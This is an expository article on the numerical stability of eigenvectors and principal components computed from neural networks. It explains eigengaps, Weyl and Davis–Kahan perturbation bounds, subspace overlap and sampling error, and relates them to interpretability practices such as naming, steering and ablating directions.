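# When eigen-directions found in neural networks are stable enough to interpret

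## What are eigen-directions, and why do researchers interpret them?

An eigen-direction is the line along an eigenvector of a matrix computed from a neural network. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often compute such a matrix, keep the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and name them. For example, they have labeled one direction in a language model "valence" (pleasant versus unpleasant), another as closeness to the default assistant persona, and a direction in the weights of an image classifier as trading cats against dogs. A name is useful only if a second, equally careful analysis would find nearly the same direction. Some matrices meet this condition, but in others the top eigenvectors are close to arbitrary, and researchers cannot tell which from the eigenvectors alone.

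A symmetric matrix M is a square table of numbers that equals its mirror image across the diagonal. An eigenvector of M is a nonzero vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with n rows has n real eigenvalues, counting repeats, and n eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to one another.

Suppose we fit an ellipse to a cloud of points in the plane. Its axes lie along the eigenvectors of the cloud's covariance matrix, and their lengths are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. If the ellipse is three times as long as it is wide, everyone who measures it will find the same long axis. If it is a circle, any line through the centre can serve as the long axis. If it is almost a circle, it does have a long axis, but a few extra points can rotate that axis by a large angle.

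Top eigenvectors are an appealing place to start when studying an object with thousands or millions of coordinates. Among all vectors of length 1, the top eigenvector of a matrix M is the vector v that makes vᵀMv largest. If M is a covariance matrix, this is the direction of greatest variance. Researchers can find top eigenvectors without labels or a prior guess about what the network represents, and can rank them by eigenvalue.

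### Four matrices

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L (the number that training tries to make small) with respect to the network's parameters θ:

H(θ) = ∇²L(θ)

The Hessian's eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along its direction. In classifiers, the spectrum typically splits into a few large eigenvalues, called the outliers, and many small ones, called the bulk. In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) computed the largest eigenvalues for an image classifier with about 23.6 million parameters and ten classes. Eight eigenvalues, from 828.6 down to 20.5, were well above the bulk, whose median was 0.0134.

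The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) compares inputs. Write ∇fᵢ(x) for the gradient of the network's i-th output on input x with respect to all the parameters. Then

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x′)

Two inputs have a large kernel value when the same parameter changes would move the outputs on both. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, points out that, for a fixed choice of outputs, an eigenvector of the kernel matrix over N inputs is a list of N numbers, one per input. It therefore has the right form to be a feature, such as "this text contains a plural noun". The Hessian is closely related, because it can be approximated from the same gradients by summing over inputs instead of parameters.

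The activation covariance describes how a layer's activations h vary around their mean μ:

Σ = average over inputs of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

Its eigenvectors are called the principal components (PCs), and PC1 has the largest eigenvalue. Finding them is called principal component analysis (PCA). The vectors h can be raw activations or averages of them. Many studies average over a whole response, or over all texts that express one emotion, then run PCA on the few dozen or few hundred averages.

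The fourth object is less uniform. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that someone trains on activations to read out a property, and researchers take probe directions and probe subspaces from several matrices. *Representation Engineering* (2023) takes pairs of stimuli, subtracts one activation vector from the other, rescales each difference d to a standard length, and runs PCA on the differences. The matrix is, up to centring,

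D = average over pairs of d dᵀ

and its first PC serves as a "reading vector" for a concept such as honesty. Another construction starts from Σ and from σ, the cross-covariance between the activations and the target property. A least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹σ. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses the same two ingredients to erase a property, here spatial extent, from an activation x:

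r(x) = x − σ σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

After this step, no linear predictor of the property does better than a constant guess. Σ⁻¹ divides by the eigenvalues of Σ, so the smallest eigenvalues, which a PCA user would discard, can affect the result most. The astronomy study guards against this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

### Naming, steering and ablating

Researchers usually name an eigenvector by ranking items by their score on it and reading the two ends of the list. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this with vectors for several hundred characters played by a language model, and PC1 ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants. Other papers check the name against ratings. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), PC1 of a set of emotion vectors correlates at 0.89 with valence at one layer, while arousal is spread over later components.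 *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern against human ratings. Across 21 sets of vectors, the median correlation of PC1 with valence is 0.90, with a range from 0.47 to 0.98, and PC2 matches arousal much less consistently. Each set has only six emotions, though, so any single correlation is weak evidence.

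A Hessian eigenvector has no such list because it is a direction in weight space. Vigna and Bontemps instead moved the weights slightly in both directions along the eigenvector and measured how the accuracy on each class changed. Along their fourth eigenvector, accuracy on cats rose as accuracy on dogs fell.

Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour, usually by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) builds a steering vector from the first PC of the differences between slow-thinking and fast-thinking activations. *Hessian Surgery* changes the weights instead. Its combination of moves along the top eigenvectors raised accuracy on cats by 7.5 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

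Ablation removes the direction instead. To take a direction u out of a vector v, one computes

v − (vᵀu / ‖u‖²) u

and looks at what stops working. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) applies this to steering vectors averaged over a prompt and its answer, with u the first PC of positive-minus-negative differences. Steering success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in one model and from 0.231 to 0.149 in another. Sometimes the eigenvectors are the nuisance: *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) removes the first ten PCs of 96 emotionally neutral passages from its valence vector, to get rid of variation that has nothing to do with emotion.

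These uses depend on different properties of the eigenvectors. Removing ten PCs together depends only on the ten-dimensional subspace they span, so it doesn't matter if the third and fourth swap order or mix. It does matter if a researcher wants to name the third PC. Steering is less sensitive to such changes than naming, but more sensitive than removing all ten. A vector 45 degrees away from the intended direction still has about 71% of its length along that direction, so a steering experiment can succeed even when its vector is far from the intended one.

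### Equal eigenvalues

An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because −v satisfies the defining equation whenever v does. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022) note in *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* that k eigenvectors have 2ᵏ equally valid sign combinations. This ambiguity is only a minor problem as long as researchers fix the sign from data. In the thinking-speed study, researchers average the scores of the slow-to-fast differences and multiply the vector by −1 if the average is negative.

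Equal eigenvalues are a worse problem. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue λ. Then for every angle φ

M(cos φ · v₁ + sin φ · v₂) = λ(cos φ · v₁ + sin φ · v₂)

so the rotated vector is an eigenvector too, and no data-driven convention about signs will single out the "real" pair. What remains unique is the eigenspace, here the plane that contains v₁ and v₂. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Any other perpendicular pair of unit vectors in the plane has the form VQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection, and

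(VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = V QQᵀ Vᵀ = VVᵀ

The matrix VVᵀ is the projector onto the plane, and it is the same for every choice of basis. The same algebra holds for any number of equal eigenvalues.

Exact ties between eigenvalues occur where there is symmetry. Lim and colleagues found them in 64% of the molecule graphs in one standard dataset. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) gives another example, a toy two-class classifier whose training data lie at two perpendicular points. Late in training, its Hessian has two equal positive eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. An analyst could correctly report one eigenvector for each class, or one for what the classes share and another for how they differ, but neither choice would be evidence of which description the classifier "uses".

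In a trained network, eigenvalues that would otherwise be equal nearly always differ, if only slightly, because of some perturbation. A perturbation is the difference between the matrix one wants and the matrix one has, whatever its cause. *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)* (2020) shows that when a small perturbation is added to a matrix with a repeated eigenvalue, the eigenvectors within that eigenspace line up with those of the perturbation itself. The two-by-two identity matrix is the simplest case. Adding a small number ε to both off-diagonal entries gives eigenvectors at 45 degrees to the axes, while adding ε to one diagonal entry and subtracting it from the other gives eigenvectors along the axes. However small ε is, the perturbation determines these directions, so a researcher who interpreted them would be interpreting noise.

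### Eigengaps and overlap

The eigengap is the distance between an eigenvalue, or a group of eigenvalues, and the nearest eigenvalue outside it. In Vigna and Bontemps's classifier, the leading eigenvalues are 828.6, 577.8, 310.7, 243.5 and 153.2. The fourth has an eigengap of 67.2, its distance from the third. Eigenvalues are near-degenerate when their gap is no larger than the error in the matrix, so whether a gap is large or small depends on that error. The same classifier's top eigenvalue was 828.6 in one run and about 556 in another. Some of that discrepancy is harmless, because the ratios between eigenvalues held steady and multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't rotate its eigenvectors. Perturbation bounds limit how far the rest of the discrepancy can rotate them.

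To compare two subspaces of the same dimension K one needs more than a single angle. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Set that pair of vectors aside, look for the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to them, and continue until there are K angles. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV. The overlap is the average of their squares:

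overlap(U, V) = (1/K) ‖UᵀV‖²

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gur-Ari and colleagues introduced it for Hessians in terms of projectors, and Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, write it equivalently as 1 − (1/2K) ‖UUᵀ − VVᵀ‖². The choice of basis drops out.

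Random K-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space have an average overlap of K/n, so an overlap of 0.3 is far above chance for ten directions among millions of parameters but equal to the chance average for 30 directions among 100. The overlap is also an average over directions, so the same value can describe different alignments. With K = 10, an overlap of 0.9 can mean that all ten angles between the subspaces are about 18 degrees, or that nine directions match exactly and the tenth is orthogonal to the other subspace. Even when two subspaces overlap perfectly, the individual eigenvectors within them can differ. Gur-Ari and colleagues observed that single Hessian eigenvectors sometimes rotate quickly inside a top subspace that hardly moves.

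### Stable against what?

A direction may be stable under one kind of change and not another, so calling it stable requires specifying the change. Four kinds matter here: the sample of inputs, the numerical method, the training seed or checkpoint, and the analyst's choices. The first two affect the estimate of one fixed matrix, so more data or computation should bring the estimated directions closer to the true ones, at least where the eigenvalues are distinct. The last two produce different matrices, so a disagreement between the resulting directions need not be an error.

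All four matrices are built from a finite set of inputs, and a different set gives different eigenvectors. For the classifier above, the subspace of the top nine Hessian directions computed from 128 images lay at an average principal angle of 24.2 degrees from the one computed from 512 images. With 256 images, the angle was 14.3 degrees. The eNTK's eigenvectors assign numbers to particular inputs, so eigenvectors from two disjoint samples can't be compared directly. One must first use the kernel to extend each one to new inputs, and Lin gives a formula for this.

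The numerical method can affect the eigenvectors even when the matrix is identical. Lim and colleagues found that the standard routines in numpy and scipy, two common Python libraries, tend to return eigenvectors that differ by a sign or a change of basis, although each routine gives the same result on every call. The solver for large sparse matrices starts from a random vector, and its signs and bases changed with every call. Studies of large networks mostly have to use iterative methods of this kind because the full matrix would not fit in memory.

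A network differs between random seeds and between training checkpoints. Lin trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 29, and the networks used a different handful of frequencies with each seed. The top eigenspaces of the kernel ought to differ between these networks, because the solutions do. Separately trained networks share no coordinate system, so comparing their eigenvectors entry by entry is meaningless. Lu and colleagues instead correlate the scores of the same characters in each model. Checkpoints from one run do share coordinates, but high overlap between them can be uninformative. Liao and Kyrillidis point out that a small enough learning rate pushes the overlap between consecutive checkpoints towards 1 whatever the network is doing, so they divide the change in the subspace by the distance the parameters moved.

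The analyst's choices, such as which layer to use, which inputs to leave out, and whether to centre and rescale the vectors, can by themselves determine the result. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few activation values are enormous, often at the first token of a text. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component (PC1) held 97% of the variance with the first position included and 3% without it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 held 99.7% after the same exclusion.

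Centring matters just as much for paired differences. If every difference runs from slow thinking to fast, the mean is the signal. PCA normally subtracts the mean first, so PC1 would describe only the variation left over. The thinking-speed study computes half of its differences in the reverse order, so the mean roughly cancels and the signal shows up as variance, which PCA can find.

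## How far does an eigenvector turn when its matrix changes slightly?

How far an eigenvector turns depends on its eigengap and on how strongly the perturbation couples it to the other eigenvectors. Let M be the symmetric matrix a researcher wants, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and unit eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …. The researcher has M + E, where the perturbation E is also symmetric. A tilde marks the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of M + E. From here on, ‖E‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which E lengthens any vector. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm in the overlap formula, and in high dimensions it is often much smaller.

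### Eigenvalues move by at most ‖E‖

Weyl's inequality limits how far each eigenvalue can move:

|λ̃ᵢ − λᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖

For the largest eigenvalue, the inequality follows from the fact that λ̃₁ is the maximum of uᵀ(M + E)u over all unit vectors u. Since uᵀMu is at most λ₁ and uᵀEu is at most ‖E‖, λ̃₁ is at most λ₁ + ‖E‖. Setting u = v₁ shows that it is also at least λ₁ − ‖E‖. The inequality needs no condition on the gaps, so a model can safely use eigenvalues. *The spectral neuron* (Shtoff, 2026) describes a prediction model whose output is an eigenvalue of a matrix that depends linearly on the inputs. Changing one input by one unit changes the output by at most the norm of the matrix that multiplies that input, whatever the other inputs are.

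A slight change to a matrix can turn its eigenvectors by a large angle, even when its eigenvalues stay the same. The lecture notes *Notes on matrix perturbation and Davis-Kahan sin(Θ) theorem* give an example in which a diagonal matrix with entries 1 + δ and 1 − δ changes into the matrix with 1 in both diagonal places and δ in both others. Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 + δ and 1 − δ, but the eigenvectors turn by 45 degrees, however small δ is. So two runs of an analysis that produce the same spectrum may still produce different eigenvectors.

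### The first-order formula

For small perturbations there is an explicit formula for the rotation, which goes back in essence to Rayleigh's work in the nineteenth century. Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019), in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, derive it for general square matrices, and the symmetric case is simpler. Replace E by tE, let t grow from 0, and follow the eigenvector v(t) that starts at vⱼ. Differentiating (M + tE)v(t) = λ(t)v(t) at t = 0 gives

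E vⱼ + M v′ = λ′ vⱼ + λⱼ v′

Multiply from the left by vⱼᵀ. The two terms with v′ cancel, which leaves λ′ = vⱼᵀE vⱼ. Multiplying by vₖᵀ instead, for some other eigenvector vₖ, gives (λⱼ − λₖ) vₖᵀv′ = vₖᵀE vⱼ. To first order, then, the perturbed eigenvector is

ṽⱼ ≈ vⱼ + sum over k ≠ j of [ vₖᵀE vⱼ / (λⱼ − λₖ) ] vₖ

Each fraction is the amount of vₖ mixed into vⱼ. Its numerator, the coupling, is an entry of E written in the basis of M's eigenvectors. In that basis, the diagonal entries of E shift the eigenvalues and the off-diagonal entries turn the eigenvectors, so a diagonal perturbation leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, however large it is. The denominator is the difference between the two eigenvalues, so the same coupling mixes in a hundred times as much of vₖ when the gap is 0.01 as when it is 1.

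Many small admixtures can together turn an eigenvector substantially, and a network's matrices have a great many eigenvectors. The admixtures are at right angles to one another, so their total size is the square root of the sum of their squares. If each of 10,000 bulk directions contributes an admixture of only 0.005, the total is √(10,000 × 0.005²) = 0.5, which turns the eigenvector by about 27 degrees even if no other eigenvalue is close to its own.

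Swapping j and k leaves the numerator unchanged and reverses the sign of the denominator. So if the perturbation adds c v₂ to v₁, it adds −c v₁ to v₂, as when two perpendicular vectors rotate together in their plane. These two changes cancel in the projector onto that plane, v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ. To first order, the space spanned by a group of eigenvectors moves only through couplings between eigenvectors inside and outside the group, and the denominators contain only the eigenvalue gaps between those inside and those outside.

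If the full norm of E coupled vⱼ to the eigenvector with the nearest eigenvalue, the formula would give a rotation of ‖E‖ divided by the eigengap, in radians. Greenbaum and colleagues give a bound of this form, with an extra factor for non-symmetric matrices, whose eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. However, the formula is an approximation for small fractions, and nearly equal eigenvalues make the fractions large.

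### Two close eigenvalues and a distant one

With two eigenvalues the rotation can be worked out exactly. Let M be diagonal with gap δ between its two entries, and let E have ε in both off-diagonal places and zeros on the diagonal. Turn the axes by an angle θ, and the off-diagonal entry of M + E becomes ε cos 2θ − (δ/2) sin 2θ. The turned axes are eigenvectors when this entry is zero, that is, when

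tan 2θ = 2ε/δ

The eigenvalues of M + E lie √(δ² + 4ε²) apart. For ε = 0.01:

| Gap of M | Rotation | Shift of each eigenvalue | Gap of M + E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57° | 0.0001 | 1.0002 |
| 0.02 | 22.5° | 0.0041 | 0.0283 |
| 0.002 | 42.1° | 0.0090 | 0.0201 |

The perturbation is the same in every row, and by Weyl's inequality no eigenvalue moves by more than 0.01. At a gap of 1, the first-order formula accurately gives an admixture of ε/δ = 0.01, or 0.57 degrees. At a gap of 0.002, it gives an admixture of 5, which is useless as an approximation, while the true rotation is close to its limit of 45 degrees. That limit holds only because the diagonal entries of this E are zero. If E also lowered the matrix's larger diagonal entry by more than δ, the eigenvalues would change places, and the top eigenvector would end up closer to v₂ than to v₁.

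The last column shows that a plot of eigenvalues can make eigenvectors look more stable than they are. Off-diagonal noise pushes close eigenvalues apart, so the observed gap in the bottom row is ten times the true one. An observed gap of about 2‖E‖ can come entirely from the noise.

The same thing happens when there is a third eigenvalue far from the other two. If M has 1.002, 1 and 0 on its diagonal, and E has 0.01 in every off-diagonal place, the top two eigenvectors still turn by about 42 degrees within their plane. The plane tilts by only 0.8 degrees, because its couplings to the third eigenvector are divided by a gap of about 1. Its overlap with the original plane is 0.9999. A label for the top eigenvector alone would mostly describe noise, but a statement about the top two together would be sound.

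Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found this structure in word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Their theory starts from the observation that words closer together in a taxonomy occur together more often. For a small tree of organisms, it predicts that the second principal component separates animals from plants. The third and fourth components have equal eigenvalues by symmetry, and together they separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Noise in real text makes these eigenvalues unequal and mixes the two contrasts. An analyst's third component might then set birds and flowers against fish and trees, which could be mistaken for a discovery about birds and flowers. Nava and Wyart therefore tested their predictions with quantities chosen to be robust to this mixing.

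### The Davis–Kahan theorem

The first-order formula requires small admixtures and a known E. Researchers usually know at most roughly how large E is, and for that situation the standard tool is the sin Θ theorem, which Davis and Kahan published in 1970. For a single eigenvector v of M with eigenvalue λ,

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / g

where θ is the angle between v and its counterpart in M + E, and g is the distance from λ to the nearest of the other eigenvalues of M + E.

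The proof is short. Let ũₖ be an eigenvector of M + E other than v's counterpart. Since Mv = λv,

ũₖᵀE v = ũₖᵀ(M + E)v − ũₖᵀM v = (λ̃ₖ − λ) ũₖᵀv

Dividing by λ̃ₖ − λ gives ũₖᵀv exactly, as almost the same fraction as in the first-order formula. The squares of ũₖᵀv over all these k add up to sin²θ. Every denominator is at least g in absolute value, and the squared numerators add up to at most ‖Ev‖², which is at most ‖E‖², so sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/g.

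The same subtraction works for a group of eigenvectors, with matrices in place of v and ũₖ. The sine of the largest principal angle between the true and perturbed eigenspaces is at most ‖E‖/g, where g is here the distance from the interval that holds the group's true eigenvalues to the nearest perturbed eigenvalue outside the group. This bound does not depend on gaps inside the group, which is why the plane in the example above is stable even though its two axes are not. If perturbed eigenvalues from outside the group lie between the group's true eigenvalues, a bound still holds with an extra factor of π/2.

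This version has an inconvenience: g mixes eigenvalues of M with eigenvalues of M + E. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2015), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, removed it. Their bound for a single eigenvector is

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / δ

where δ is the eigengap of M alone. For one vector, Weyl's inequality explains the factor of 2. If ‖E‖ is less than half of δ, the neighbouring eigenvalues cannot have moved more than halfway towards λ, so g is at least δ/2. If ‖E‖ is larger than that, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the bound is true but empty. For a group of K consecutive eigenvectors, their theorem limits the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles to 4K‖E‖²/δ². That sum equals K(1 − overlap), so

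overlap ≥ 1 − (2‖E‖/δ)²

The theorem holds for any two symmetric matrices, and the angle between their eigenvectors is the same whichever one we call the true matrix. A researcher can therefore use the observed gap as δ, as long as ‖E‖ is a fair estimate of the error. Interpretability researchers have begun to use such bounds. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes a Davis–Kahan bound for projectors that uses the gap of the true matrix.

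These bounds require large gaps. To guarantee an angle below 30 degrees, δ must be at least 4‖E‖. For an angle below 10 degrees, it must be at least about 11.5‖E‖. In Vigna and Bontemps's image classifier, the fourth Hessian eigenvalue has an eigengap of 67.2, so the 30-degree guarantee requires ‖E‖ to be at most 16.8, about 2% of the largest eigenvalue.

### Singular vectors

Many analyses start from a rectangular table, such as N inputs by d activation coordinates, which has singular vectors instead of eigenvectors. Each right singular vector has one number per coordinate, and these vectors are the principal components if the researcher has centred the activations. Each left singular vector has one number per input, which is then that input's score on the matching component, up to scale. Wedin extended the sin Θ theorem to singular vectors in 1972, with gaps between singular values in the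 denominator of the bound. One can derive such a result by placing the table X and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks of a larger symmetric matrix, whose nonzero eigenvalues are the nonzero singular values of X and their negatives.

Wedin's theorem gives a single bound for the left and right singular vectors. Cai and Zhang (2016) derived separate bounds in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* and proved that they are the best possible up to a constant factor. If the noise is independent with equal variance in every entry and the signal is strong enough, the error bound for the left singular vectors grows with the square root of the number of rows, and the bound for the right ones with the square root of the number of columns. For a matrix with 100 averaged responses as rows and 6,400 dimensions as columns, the bound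 for the direction in activation space is eight times the bound for the scores of the responses. A researcher can rank the responses almost correctly along PC1, and so name it well, even when the direction used for steering is much less accurate.

### A small gap permits rotation without forcing it

These theorems show that a gap that is large compared with ‖E‖ is sufficient for stability, but it isn't necessary. In the two-by-two example with a gap of 0.002, the eigenvectors do not turn at all if E's off-diagonal entries are replaced by 0.01 and −0.01 on its diagonal, with the 0.01 added to the larger entry of M. ‖E‖ is the same as before, so the bound 2‖E‖/δ is still 2 × 0.01/0.002 = 10, which is too large to guarantee stability.

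A toy example from Yu and colleagues makes the same point, though they use it for another purpose. The true and perturbed matrices are both diagonal, with entries 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 54, 37, 32, 23, 21 respectively. For the second to fourth eigenvectors, the classical theorem does not apply because the perturbed fifth eigenvalue, 21, lies inside the interval from 20 to 40. Their version does apply, but ‖E‖ is 11 and the gap is 10, so its bound is too large to rule out any rotation. Yet the eigenvectors have not moved, because both matrices are diagonal with their entries in the same order.

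The bounds are also loose in more realistic cases. Yu and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations in 200 dimensions, with variance 2 in ten directions and variance 1 in the rest. They measured the distance between the true and estimated ten-dimensional eigenspaces by the square root of the summed squared sines of the principal angles between them, which cannot exceed √10, or 3.16. The median distance was 1.80, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.68, far above the chance level of 0.05. The median of their bound was 7.30. The classical bound had a median of 376 and gave no bound for 25 of the datasets. Both medians exceed the largest possible distance, so in a typical dataset neither theorem could confirm the substantial overlap between the true and estimated subspaces.

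The Davis–Kahan bound can also be too loose for numerical error. Iterative methods often approximate eigenvectors by solving a small eigenvalue problem inside a trial subspace. *Sharp error bounds for Ritz vectors and approximate singular vectors* (Nakatsukasa, 2018) derives bounds for these approximations that can be tighter than Davis–Kahan by an arbitrarily large factor. They can be informative even where Davis–Kahan guarantees no accuracy.

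The bound can be loose because the last step of the proof above replaces the coupling between v and the perturbed eigenvectors outside its group with ‖E‖. This allows for a perturbation that puts its whole strength into the worst possible pair. Some perturbations do reach or approach this worst case. Yu and colleagues give examples in which their bound is exact or nearly so, and in the table above the rotation at a gap of 1 is half of what the bound allows. If a near-degenerate pair stays stable under one perturbation, we can therefore conclude only that this perturbation did not couple the two eigenvectors.

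### Moderate gaps and random noise

If random error seldom finds the worst pair, a bound that includes the coupling should need a smaller gap. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition*, proved one for the leading p eigenvectors. It applies when the gap δ = λₚ − λₚ₊₁ is at least 4‖E‖ and at most a quarter of |λₚ|. Write θ for the largest principal angle between the true and perturbed eigenspaces. Then

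sin θ ≤ 24 [ (‖E‖/|λₚ|) log(6‖M‖/δ) + r²x/δ ]

Here r is the number of leading eigenvalues, counted until they have dropped at least |λₚ|/2 below λₚ, and x is the largest coupling |vᵢᵀE vⱼ| among the first r eigenvectors. The bound now divides the full norm of E by the eigenvalue itself, which is at least four times the gap, and divides only x by the gap. The condition δ ≥ 4‖E‖ limits the higher-order effects of E, so they at most double the bound on the first-order effect.

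The gain can be large because ‖E‖ grows much faster with n than x does. For a symmetric n-by-n matrix of independent noise with variance 1, ‖E‖ is about 2√n, while the coupling between two fixed directions is at most of order log n. If n = 10,000 and the only nonzero eigenvalues of M are 20,000 and 19,000, then ‖E‖ is about 200, and the bound of Yu and colleagues gives sin θ ≤ 0.4, or 24 degrees. The first-order formula gives a typical component of 1/1,000 along the second eigenvector and √10,000/20,000 = 0.005 along all the others together, for a rotation of about 0.3 degrees.

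The new theorem explains why the rotation is so small, but its bound is too loose to guarantee a small rotation here. With the factor of 24, and with log n in place of x, the bound on the sine of the angle is about 2, which is uninformative because no sine exceeds 1. The theorem is useful for showing how the error scales as matrices grow, but a researcher with one matrix of moderate size will learn more by estimating the couplings directly.

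The assumption that E is unrelated to the eigenvectors is reasonable when the error comes from sampling and the inputs are independent draws from the population. For an activation covariance, the coupling between two principal components is essentially the sample average of the product of an input's scores on the two components. Over the whole population this product averages to zero, because principal components are uncorrelated. In a sample of independent draws, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the coupling shrinks as the sample grows. The assumption fails more easily when the inputs are tokens from a few long texts, or when a handful of unusual inputs have extreme scores on both components. If the sample leaves out some kind of text altogether, the error is systematic and there is no reason to expect any cancellation.

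Even with independent draws, x may not be much smaller than ‖E‖. If two components account for nearly all the variance, nearly all the sampling error lies in their plane, and x is about as large as ‖E‖. The refinement helps when many directions of modest variance contribute to the error, because they raise ‖E‖ without coupling the leading components to one another.

Independent noise can also turn eigenvectors in a consistent direction. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Geometric bias in eigenspace perturbation under random heterogeneous noise*, studied noise that averages to zero but is stronger in some rows of the matrix than in others. E then averages to zero, but E² does not. Its average is a diagonal matrix R that holds the total noise variance of each row. When M has two positive eigenvalues and no others, the perturbed top eigenvector acquires a component along v₂ of about

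v₂ᵀR v₁ / (λ₁(λ₁ − λ₂))

If every row is equally noisy, R is a multiple of the identity and this term is zero. In simulations with matrices of 1,200 rows, Liu and colleagues averaged this component over 300 draws of the noise, and the tilt remained. The tilt is usually small. With their top eigenvalue of 360 and their most uneven noise, the formula gives about 2.5 degrees for a gap of 20, and a tenth of that for a gap of 200. The tilt stays within the plane of v₁ and v₂, so it doesn't bias the plane itself. But the top eigenvectors of two independent samples with the same uneven noise will tilt the same way, so they can be closer to each other than either is to the true eigenvector.

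## How much data and computation does an eigenvector need?

An eigenvector computed from a network differs from the one a researcher wants because the matrix comes from a limited sample of inputs and because, for a large matrix, the solver stops before it has found the eigenvectors exactly. More data reduces the sampling error and more computation reduces the numerical error, but neither can make up for a lack of the other.

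### The sampling error of a principal component

Suppose a researcher has n independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The coupling between two principal components is the sample average of the product of an input's scores on them. For Gaussian data the two scores are independent, with variances λⱼ and λₖ, so their product has variance λⱼλₖ and its average over n inputs has variance λⱼλₖ/n. The first-order formula divides the coupling by the gap. The amount of vₖ mixed into the sample's version of vⱼ therefore averages zero, with variance

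λⱼλₖ / (n(λⱼ − λₖ)²)

Statisticians usually know this classical result from T. W. Anderson's textbook. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) states it as a limit for a fixed number of dimensions and growing n. The result depends on the eigenvalues only through their ratio.

If the eigenvalues are 10 and 9, then with n = 1,000 the variance is 90/1,000 = 0.09, so the typical admixture is 0.3 and the typical rotation is about 17 degrees. With n = 100 the formula gives an admixture of 0.95, which is too large for a first-order approximation. A direct calculation shows that the top eigenvector lies closer to v₂ than to v₁ in about 30% of such samples, so 100 inputs are too few for a usable estimate. Even with n = 1,000 this happens in about 5% of samples. Reducing the typical rotation to 5 degrees takes about 12,000 inputs. If the eigenvalues were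 10 and 5, 100 inputs would be enough for a typical rotation of 8 degrees. If they were 10 and 9.9, even a typical rotation of 17 degrees would take about 110,000 inputs.

### North's rule of thumb

The sampling error of an eigenvalue is simpler. In the same limit its standard error is

λ√(2/n)

which does not depend on the other eigenvalues. Climate scientists have used this since 1982, when North and colleagues turned it into a rule of thumb for maps of air pressure and temperature. (In that field, principal components go by the name of empirical orthogonal functions.) A researcher computes the error of each eigenvalue, and treats eigenvalues whose error bars overlap as one group. At n = 100 the bars are 10 ± 1.4 and 9 ± 1.3, so the two eigenvectors belong together. At n = 1,000 they are 10 ± 0.45 and 9 ± 0.40, and the pair passes.

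With that pass, the estimated eigenvector is still typically rotated by 17 degrees. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, give an explicit estimate of the eigenvector's error, which North and colleagues did not. If the top eigenvalue only just passes, the expected correlation between the estimated and true eigenvectors is about 0.94, an angle of about 20 degrees. This holds for any reasonably large n, because a larger sample also lets a smaller gap pass. The figure includes only mixing with the nearest neighbour, and in the winter pressure data they analysed, the second eigenvector accounted for only about half of the expected error in the leading one.

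Researchers also differ in how strictly they apply the rule. Gille's lecture notes, *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, describe λ√(2/n) as a 95% confidence limit and suggest distrusting neighbouring eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closer than that. But λ√(2/n) is one standard error, and at a gap of that size the admixture formula gives 0.71, which is far too much mixing to interpret either vector alone. Gille sensibly advises treating such neighbours as a coupled pair, which may well be meaningful even if the individual vectors are not.

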